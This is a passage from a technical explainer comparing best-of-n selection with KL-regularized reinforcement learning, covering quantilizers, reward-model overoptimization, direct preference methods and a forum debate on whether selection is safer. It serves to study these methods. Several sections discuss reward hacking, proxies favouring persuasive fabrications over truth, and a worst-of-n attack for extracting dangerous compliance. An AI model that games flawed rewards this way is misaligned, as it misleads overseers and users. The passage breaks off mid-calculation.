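The adaptive rule estimates the tail from the highest scores in each batch and uses that estimate to move between best-of-n and the χ² rule. In tests on math and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-n often lost accuracy at large n, and the χ² rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher peak accuracy than the χ² rule and avoided best-of-n's decline. But the tail estimate is noisy below about 50 draws, and no estimate from a batch of that size could reveal a one-in-a-million outlier.

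### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers proposed a cap like that of best-of-n before anyone applied the method to language models. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor defined a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is very probably safe but selecting as hard as possible might return the rotten one.

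A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16 and returns the one-in-a-million outlier equally often. But it uses the cap more fully, so if scores follow a standard normal distribution, its average score is 1.97, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Its KL is also higher, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. As an earlier section described, the quantilizer has the highest win rate for a given limit on the density ratio.

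*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal in the worst case. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output and overrates the reference model's outputs by k on average. In the worst case, all the error falls on the output whose probability the policy has raised most, so the loss is k times the policy's largest density ratio to the reference model. This loss is 16k for both best-of-16 and the quantilizer that samples from the top 1/16 of outputs, but the quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward of any policy with that worst-case loss. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed, exponential tilting has no largest density ratio, so its worst-case loss is unlimited at any KL above zero.

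Best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q. Given the second-highest score among the n draws, the winner is a random output from everything that scores higher, and q is the fraction of outputs above that score. For n = 16, q averages 2/17, or about 12%, and 1/q averages exactly 16.

This identity lets us apply another of Kwa and colleagues' theorems to best-of-n. The theorem assumes that the proxy reward's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As a threshold on the proxy reward rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it then approaches the reference model's average, because almost every extreme score comes from a huge error on an otherwise ordinary output. Raising n raises the threshold, so best-of-n's gain in average true reward also goes to zero as n goes to infinity. The n·p cap limits the harm from selection, but it doesn't make selecting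 on a bad proxy useful.

The guarantee is relative to the trusted distribution, so it offers little protection if harmful outputs are already common in that distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is the problem with the 50-step agent.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments by training agents to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three and got low true reward. The quantilizers always did better than these agents, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot environment, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

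### When the outlier deserves its score

Suppose the one-in-a-million output is a correct proof of a hard theorem, and its reward of 100 is accurate. Best-of-16 still finds it only about 16 times in a million, and it would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding it. The KL-regularized optimum with the same KL divergence returns the proof 16% of the time, and because the reward is accurate, its average true reward is 16.6.

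Which policy is better depends on whether the proxy can overrate outputs or only underrate them. Carey proves that quantilizers lose their advantage when the proxy can underrate outputs by any amount but overrate them by no more than some c. Taking the highest-scoring output then guarantees a true reward of at least its score minus c. If c is 5, an output that scores 100 has a true reward of at least 95. A reliable proof checker has a c close to zero, so a cap on rare outputs adds little safety and prevents the policy from returning many correct proofs. A reward model that judges essays has no such guaranteed limit on how much it can overrate them.

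*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that the added safety probably would not justify this. The objection is strongest for tasks like the proof, where success is rare and easy to verify. For ordinary requests, the best answers are often not much better than those at the 99th percentile, so the cap reduces quality less.

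The 16% figure is for the mathematical optimum, and a training run can't exploit an outlier it never samples. With 100,000 draws from the reference model, the chance of seeing the one-in-a-million output at least once is 9.5%, and with a million draws it is 63%. But if milder versions of the exploit also score well, training can reinforce them and make the extreme version steadily more probable. Best-of-n can't do this because it always draws from the same reference model.

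## Do policies trained by reinforcement learning reach the same optimum?

Policies trained by reinforcement learning usually don't reach the KL-regularized optimum. At any given KL, that optimum gets at least as much reward as best-of-n, but trained policies often get much less. Some of their KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward, and one network has to serve every prompt. But training can move a policy much farther from the reference model than best-of-n can with any practical n. In 2025 experiments on math problems, reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent, but the trained models solved fewer problems than the reference models when both had hundreds of attempts.

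### The optimum and the end of training

The exponential tilt is the best of all possible policies for a given reward, reference model and β. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps. Each step draws outputs from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The result depends on the number and size of the steps and the number of samples, as well as on β. Some training runs have no KL penalty, so their optimum is a policy that always gives the top-scoring output. These runs normally end long before they reach it.

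If we know a trained policy's average reward and its KL, we can work out how far it is from a tilt. Let π be the trained policy and π_t the tilt with the same average reward. The log density ratio of the tilt is r/β − log Z. This is linear in the reward, so its average is the same under both policies, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_t‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_t).

Among policies with the same average reward, the tilt has the smallest KL from the reference policy. If a trained policy has the same average reward but a larger KL, the difference is exactly its KL from the tilt. When rewards are normally distributed, the tilt matches the gain of best-of-16 with a KL of 1.56 nats, so a trained policy with the same gain and a KL of 10 nats would be 8.4 nats from the tilt. The equality also holds for averages over prompts, provided the tilt uses the same β for every prompt.

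### The 2022 experiments

Most later comparisons start from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because measuring true reward with human judges is expensive, the researchers replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The reference model was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

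They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the reference model. With the reference model's average gold reward set to zero, the curves that fit best were

best-of-n: d(α − β·d),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is not the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL.

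Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions remained accurate when they tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw at small distances, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. If rewards are bell-shaped, the square-root ceiling limits the gain to about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d, so the formula must fail close to the reference model.

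The proxy reward eventually rose roughly in proportion to d under both methods, as the square-root ceiling would suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α to noise. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a gain in proxy reward divides between gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of each extra point of proxy reward is gold reward. Noise of this kind never makes the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute its decline mainly to proxies failing on outputs unlike those in their training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

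Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and then to lower it. Stiennon and colleagues had also found in 2020 that reinforcement learning used more KL at equal average reward. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, while the KL of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous one produced.

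Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. The main difference was therefore how much KL each method used to raise the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gives clean trends within each method.

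They also added KL penalties of various sizes to the reinforcement learning. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as it should if it brings the policy closer to the optimum for the proxy. But it didn't measurably raise the gold reward at a given KL, and it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

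### Direct preference methods

Since 2022, many developers have replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single training step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward with the earlier formula for a policy's effective objective, β times the log density ratio plus a constant, and trains the policy directly to predict which of two answers people preferred. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning if the usual model of human preferences is correct.

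In practice, DPO, IPO and SLiC also eventually get worse as the KL increases. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used each method with seven values of β to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones, and the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. With weak KL penalties, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC, and the smallest model was the most prone.

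The 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fit these results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data confirm that performance rises and then falls as KL grows, but they can't show which of the two 2022 formulas describes the decline. The 2026 scaling law discussed earlier doesn't settle this either, because the researchers didn't train the tilted policy.

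### Where the extra KL goes

Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase its KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, because the KL of whole outputs counts every change in their probabilities. Suppose an answer involves 100 independent choices of wording that the reward model ignores, and the reference model makes each choice either way with equal probability. If training happens to shift each choice to 60–40, it adds about 2.0 nats of KL, more than the total for best-of-16. Best-of-n adds no KL of this kind because it leaves the relative probabilities of equally scored outputs unchanged.

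The amount of wasted KL depends on training details. In the BOND paper, Sessa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B twice to imitate the best of two samples from an earlier copy of itself, called the anchor. In one run they replaced the anchor every 50 steps, and in the other they updated it a little at every step by averaging its parameters with the current policy's. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL was significantly lower with the averaged anchor.

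A second source of wasted KL is that one network has to answer every prompt. The tilt raises the probability of long answers only on prompts where they score higher. Suppose a network answers two prompts at either of two lengths, each with probability 50%, and the longer answer scores higher on only one of them. Raising the longer answer's probability to 90% on that prompt gives a KL of 0.37 nats there, or 0.18 averaged over both prompts. If the network instead learns to favor longer answers on every prompt, the KL is 0.37 on both and the reward is no higher. On a third prompt, where the shorter answer is better, favoring the longer one would lower the reward.

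Rafailov and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They measured how well an answer's length predicted its log density ratio under DPO, and found that length was a better predictor for smaller models and for models with a tighter KL budget. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not prevent the decline.

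A trained policy also has to generalize from the rewards it saw in training to new prompts, while best-of-n uses the reward model to score candidates for each new prompt directly. The tilt formula assumes that the reward of every possible answer to every prompt is available, so a trained policy can fall short of the tilt even if it has learned everything it can from its training prompts.

The KL penalty applies to the average over prompts, so the ideal trained policy moves farther from the base policy on some prompts than on others, as in the earlier example with two reward spreads. This unevenness raises the reward for a given average KL, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning is less efficient than best-of-n. But it can make the average misleading, since a policy with an average KL of 10 nats could have a KL of 1 nat on nine prompts out of ten and 91 nats on the tenth.

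### Resampling from a policy that has moved

Reaching a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference model with best-of-n takes about e²¹, or 1.3 billion, samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this many because each step samples from the policy as updated by earlier steps.

The identity that best-of-n applied to best-of-n gives best-of-n² shows how much this matters. Suppose a network could learn to imitate best-of-2 perfectly, and then best-of-2 of its new self, and so on. Its distance from the original reference model would grow like this:

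| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1 million | 12.9 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 19.8 |

After the first few rounds, each one adds almost log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Thirty rounds of ideal imitation would need two samples per answer in each round, instead of a billion per answer. Real imitation is imperfect, and a network needs many prompts to learn each round, but the reduction in sampling is large enough to outweigh a lot of inefficiency.

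Resampling helps most when the reward rises gradually with progress toward a rare output. Suppose an output requires ten particular choices, and the reference model makes each of them 10% of the time. The full output has a probability of one in ten billion, so best-of-n would need about 7 billion draws for an even chance of finding it. If each choice adds to the score separately, training can make all ten more likely from a few hundred samples, because each choice appears in about a tenth of them. If the reward comes only when all ten are right, those samples will almost certainly contain no success, and training will not improve the policy.

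### Training a network to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n is a useful training target because its distribution is known. If a network trained to imitate best-of-n does better than one trained by ordinary methods, the target or training procedure must be part of the reason ordinary training falls short of the optimum, along with any limits of the network.

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to collect its outputs and fine-tune the model to make them more probable. With unlimited data this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved the model. This is probably because each example carries little information. The KL divergence of best-of-8 from the original model is 1.20 nats for the whole answer, or about 0.01 nats per token for a 100-token answer.

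Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n samples, which otherwise go to waste. Under best-of-n, the log density ratio of an output is log n + (n − 1)·log F. The average of log F is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The difference between the log density ratios of the best and the worst draw therefore averages

(n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

Relative to the reference model, best-of-8 sampling raises the log of the best draw's probability divided by the worst's by 18.15 on average, so it typically favors the best draw by a factor of tens of millions. BoNBoN penalizes the squared difference between the trained model's increase in this log ratio and 18.15, so the regularization strength needs no tuning.

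However, the number is right only on average. Under best-of-8 itself, the difference has a standard deviation of about 8.6 across pairs. Pushing every pair toward the same value leads to a policy slightly different from best-of-n, although Gui and colleagues treat best-of-n as the exact minimizer of this penalty.

Used alone, the penalty has a more serious problem. It constrains only how probable one answer is relative to another, so the model can satisfy it by making both less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning term, which keeps the best answers probable.

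They tested BoNBoN on Pythia 2.8B, with n = 8, on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate against the reference model, but when they did, they nearly doubled the average length of the answers. BoNBoN changed the length very little. As noted earlier, the estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length. In the published samples, from models with win rates of about 85%, the answers from DPO and IPO are often several times as long as BoNBoN's.

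Exact best-of-8 wins 8/9 ≈ 89% of comparisons, and a win rate of 85% corresponds to best-of-6. By this measure the network imitated selection well. But the reward model that ranked the training samples also scored the results, so the experiment measures how well the network imitates selection, not whether people would prefer its answers.

On a summarization task, Sessa and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 directly, and compared this with repeatedly imitating best-of-2 or best-of-4 samples from an anchor model they updated every 1,000 steps. Direct imitation stopped improving early, and sooner for smaller n. Repeated imitation, which resampled from the updated anchor, kept raising the reward with essentially the same trade-off between reward quantile and KL, at least over the range they tested.

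For Gemma 7B, they compared their practical version, J-BOND, with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, using four KL penalties between 0.001 and 1. J-BOND got more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE did with any of the penalties. The researchers also tested the best checkpoints of each method on standard benchmarks:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
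| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The quality of ordinary answers differed less. Google's Gemini compared each model's answers with those of three other open models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average advantage over REINFORCE was between 0.01 and 0.03. The Gemma experiment shows that REINFORCE did not reach the optimum, but not how close J-BOND came to it, because the experiment did not include best-of-n itself. Both methods used the same model and reward model, so the network's limits did not cause REINFORCE's shortfall.

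### Can training solve what the reference model can't?

Math and programming tasks allow a stricter comparison because a program can check each answer and assign a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

In theory, with a pass-or-fail reward, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. It would therefore have a higher pass@k than the reference model at every k, on every problem that the reference model solves sometimes but not always. For instance, if the odds rise 40-fold, the success rate on a problem that the reference model solves in 1% of attempts would rise to 29%.

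Real training doesn't follow this pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before reinforcement learning (the reference models) and after it, on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the reference models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter reference model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Two trained models that were nearly 30% ahead on competition problems with one attempt also fell behind with more.

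After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. During one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Pass@256 recovered only partly when the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its outputs were as varied as the reference model's.

One objection is that a model given many attempts is more likely to guess the right number after bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model could solve. The reference model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible.

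They go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the reference models. The evidence for this is more limited. The reference model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 solutions each. On a set of competition problems, the reference model also solved nearly all of the problems that the trained model solved.

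Yue and colleagues also measured how far training falls short of best-of-n by comparing the trained model's success rate in one attempt with the reference model's pass@256. On new problems similar to the training set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points for the algorithms they report, and it stayed above 40 for all six they tried. Best-of-256 has a KL of at most 4.55 nats, so a policy that close to the reference model could in principle do over 40 points better than the trained models. The comparison favors best-of-256, though, because that method checks its attempts against the correct answer to the problem it is solving.

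These runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left the single-attempt success rate about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The theoretical optimum at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would solve nearly every problem that the reference model can solve at all. The penalty was far too weak to matter to that optimum, but it still made the result of training worse. This was a single setting, and the result may not hold in others.

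### Why rare solutions disappear

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of the problem by how the standard algorithm, GRPO, learns. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Yue and colleagues drew 8 answers per problem in their controlled runs, which has the following consequence for hard problems:

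| Reference model's success rate | Chance of solving it in 256 attempts | Chance that a group of 8 has no correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 99% |

Best-of-256 usually solves a problem with a 1% success rate, but 92% of the groups drawn for it in training contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Updates from easier problems keep changing the same network, and they probably make some rare but correct approaches rarer still. Larger groups should help, since the chance that a group has no correct answer falls to 72% with 32 answers. Yue and colleagues tried groups of 32 and found that pass@k improved slightly, but the reference model still overtook the trained one as k grew.

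Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They chose 20 problems near that boundary, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned on them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three math benchmarks, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the reference models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

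The gain came from combining outside solutions, problem selection and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can produce it. Yue and colleagues found that outside solutions alone help. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its reference model at every k they plotted.

Other researchers are more optimistic about reinforcement learning without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve, and studies that reach more favorable conclusions by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model with much more training would overtake the reference model. They used small models by the standards of the leading laboratories, and their coding example had 832 training steps, so the results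 are weak evidence about the largest runs.

Pass@256 also can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it can in principle produce any solution. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 would rise from 2.5% to 92%, and the problem would appear to have gone from unsolvable to solved. Best-of-n could in principle have reached the same success rate by drawing about 100 times as many samples from the original model.

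## Is selection safer than training at the same KL?

Selection has stronger guarantees than training at the same KL, but experiments don't show that it exploits a flawed reward any less. Equal KL puts the same limit on how much harm a flawed reward can cause with either method. Best-of-n is further limited because it can't make any output more than n times as probable. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can adjust the selection or turn it off, but anyone who samples the model directly can still get its bad outputs. Many systems now train a model and then select among its outputs, and the combination can move much farther from the original model than the two steps suggest separately.

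### The argument for equal risk

The argument has three premises. Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized training aim at the same distribution, the exponential tilt of the reference model by the reward. KL from the reference model measures how much optimization a method has applied. The harm from a flawed reward depends on how strongly a method optimizes that reward. If all three hold, a trained policy and a best-of-n system with the same KL are equally likely to go wrong.

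As earlier sections showed, the first premise is only approximately true. At practical values of n, best-of-n tilts by the log quantile instead of the raw reward, and trained policies usually fall well short of the tilt.

The second premise goes back to OpenAI's 2022 article *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which proposed KL as the measure of optimization but also warned that "not all nats are equal". Gao and colleagues add that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL budget. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except on one prompt in 10,000, where it always gives a harmful answer that the reference model gives one time in a billion. Its average KL from the reference model is only about 0.002 nats.

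Even within one method, the same KL can carry different risks. Gao and colleagues estimate what would happen if developers split reinforcement learning into k rounds and trained a new proxy on fresh human comparisons before each one. If the constants α and β in their formula stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold reward is

d(α − β·log(d/k)).

With four rounds, the gold reward peaks at four times the distance, or 16 times the KL. A policy trained over four rounds could therefore still be improving at a KL well past the peak for a policy trained against a single proxy. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when there are too many rounds.

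### The Alignment Forum exchange

In the Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) argued that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering for getting a model to use its abilities helpfully. Filtering here means keeping only the outputs that score well, as best-of-n does.

A commenter called davidad objected that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In davidad's argument, a model that predicts internet text has learned real correlations between what raters notice, such as whether an answer looks well reasoned, and what they care about, such as whether it is consistent with other information. Reinforcement learning breaks these correlations by optimizing what raters notice. Filtering finished outputs preserves them, so the outputs that pass the filter are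 more likely to be good in the way the raters assumed. The failure under reinforcement learning is called causal Goodhart, in which a proxy and a goal are correlated because of a common cause, and optimization then raises the proxy directly.

Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends at the exponential tilt, which didn't seem to cause more of these problems than best-of-n. The mathematics supports this reply. Neither the tilt nor best-of-n changes the relative probabilities of equally scored outputs, so under both, outputs with a given proxy score are as good on average as they were under the reference model. Buck was not fully satisfied, because the reply depends on the KL penalty, and he later said that the two policies are not the same. He claimed that nobody can tell which does worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how the overseer's scores relate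 to true quality.

So davidad's argument has to be about trained policies that don't reach the tilt. Sam Marks gave an example that he worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model has three parts, where part A promotes both truth and persuasiveness, part B only truth, and part C only persuasiveness. Each output mixes the three with weights that sum to one, and raters see only its persuasiveness. Filtering for persuasiveness also selects for truth, because part A produces both. Training can change only the weights, so if part C is more persuasive than part A, training moves all the weight to C.

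To see what happens at equal KL, let the weights start out equal and let the parts' contributions follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 1 and 2. If truth and persuasiveness are all that distinguish one output from another, the results are:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.61 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
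| Exponential tilt | 2.61 | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Trained weights, limited to the same KL | 2.61 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Trained weights, no KL limit | infinite | 2.00 | 0 |

The tilt raises truth slightly more than best-of-36 does, while training the weights at the same KL halves truth. Paul Christiano replied that training fails here because the model can't increase truth and persuasiveness together, and that with a KL penalty only a limitation of this kind can cause the failure. Marks himself doubted that the example had much to do with the overoptimization in real experiments, since best-of-n overoptimizes there too.

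Erik Jenner gave a simpler version, with two correlated quantities X and Y. Picking the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 also gives an unusually high Y. Changing the distribution to raise only X leaves Y unchanged and takes more KL for the same gain in X. If X and Y are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, best-of-1000 raises X by 3.24 standard deviations at a KL of 5.9 nats, while raising X alone by that much takes 7.0 nats, or 27.6 if the correlation is 0.9. A KL limit therefore makes a strong correlation hard to break but does little to preserve a weak one.

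The commenters also disagreed about the 2022 experiments. Buck cited the finding that gold reward has a similar relationship to proxy reward under both methods, though he doubted that it was much evidence about the long term. LawrenceC answered that reinforcement learning has a much larger KL than best-of-n at equal proxy reward. davidad replied that this was not true with a global KL penalty, which penalizes distance from the original model and not just the size of each update. LawrenceC then pointed out that the runs with this penalty still had a significantly larger KL than best-of-n. The forum marks davidad's comment as no longer endorsed by its author.

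Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look about equally risky at equal proxy reward. At equal KL, the trained policies exploited the proxy less than best-of-n did, because reinforcement learning took more KL both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. These results don't support the claim that selection is safer at the same KL.

davidad was worried about a different gap: human ratings are only a proxy for what a group of researchers would conclude with unlimited time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture this gap, since they compare a learned reward with a stand-in for human ratings.

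Jenner also suggested that filtering may seem safe only because nobody can, in practice, filter hard enough to match a trained model. LawrenceC similarly argued that reinforcement learning finds outputs 30 nats from the original model, but that taking the best of e³⁰ draws (about ten trillion) wouldn't clearly be safe either. A later post, *Take 13*, favors conditioning on a high score that people still regularly reach, which exploits raters less than maximizing the score does, though it concedes that performance tends to be worse.

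### What equal KL does guarantee

The third premise holds in one respect. An output's overestimate is its proxy reward minus its true reward. The inequality behind the square-root ceiling applies to any function of the output, so it also limits the average overestimate. If the overestimates of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, no policy with a KL of K nats can have an average overestimate above s√(2K). At 1.84 nats the limit is 1.92s, whether the developer used selection or training.

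When the proxy's errors are well behaved, best-of-n and the exponential tilt with the same KL overestimate the reward by similar amounts. Suppose the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the proxy adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/3. The average overestimate is then 0.51 for best-of-16 and 0.55 for the tilt. No policy with the same KL can have an average overestimate above 1.11.

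If the overestimates are heavy-tailed, a KL limit gives no guarantee, but best-of-n's cap still applies. LawrenceC's example in the forum thread has a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. He doubted that any KL penalty could improve the ordinary sentences without making the policy repeat the adversarial one. His doubt is justified in this example, because keeping the adversarial sentence's probability below 1% requires a β of about 10,800 or more. The average reward of the ordinary sentences then rises by less than 0.1 points, compared with 49.5 points for filtering.

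Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed, independent errors are harmless in the limit for both filtering and the tilt. If the true reward has no maximum, the average true reward of outputs above the proxy threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises.

### Where the optimization happens

The comparisons so far cover only the probabilities of outputs to a given prompt, but how each system produces its outputs matters for new prompts. Best-of-n keeps the reference model's weights and uses the scorer to evaluate the candidates for every answer. Training uses the reward to change the weights, and the trained policy then responds to new prompts without the scorer.

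Best-of-16 therefore stays within 1.84 nats of the reference model on every prompt, including untested kinds of prompt. For a trained policy, a small average KL on test prompts doesn't limit the KL on other prompts. Suppose a scorer rewards confident answers to trivia questions and cautious answers to medical ones. A model trained mostly on trivia might also answer medical questions confidently, while best-of-n would select a cautious answer if it had drawn one. But if the scorer wrongly rewards confidence everywhere, best-of-n applies that mistake to every medical question, while the trained model might have stayed cautious there.

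Selection is also easy to undo, because setting n to 1 restores the original model exactly. A developer can use a different n for each kind of request, or replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model. A reviewer can compare each winner with the n − 1 rejected candidates, which are ordinary outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 beats the runner-up by about half a standard deviation on average, so a winner that leads by ten standard deviations is worth checking.

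The main argument against selection is that it can favor responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, and it does this anew on every prompt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block) describes how performance can fall as n grows for this reason. Testing also takes more sampling, since best-of-16 needs 16 draws for each test answer.

Selection also leaves the generator able to produce bad outputs. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time. With an accurate scorer, best-of-16 complies only if all 16 draws do, which essentially never happens. But someone who can sample the model directly has a 63% chance of getting it to comply within 100 attempts. Balashankar and colleagues call this attack worst-of-n, because the attacker keeps the lowest-scoring of n outputs. Its density ratio is n(1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹, the mirror image of best-of-n's. Training can make the attack less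 effective by lowering the 1% rate.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the outputs that selection keeps. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter in a book on training from human feedback, describes this method, sometimes used after reinforcement learning, as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. The resulting model answers new prompts without the scorer, so it loses the advantages of selection.

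### Selecting from a trained model

Balashankar and colleagues observe that developers rarely use a trained model without some further procedure, such as best-of-n, when it answers. An earlier section gave the effective objective of such a system as s/β + (n − 1)·log G, where s is the training reward and G is an output's quantile, by the selection reward r, among the trained model's outputs. The output's density ratio relative to the original model is therefore

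[exp(s/β)/Z]·n·Gⁿ⁻¹.

The combined KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners. The part that comes from n·Gⁿ⁻¹ averages log n − (n−1)/n, as before. The part that comes from training would average the trained model's own KL if the winners were typical of its outputs. They usually aren't, so there is a third term:

combined KL = KL of training + [log n − (n−1)/n] + (average s of the winners − average s of the trained model)/β.

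The third term is positive if the outputs that selection prefers also score well on the training reward. Suppose training has moved the model 10 nats, and that s and r follow bell curves. Best-of-16 then gives:

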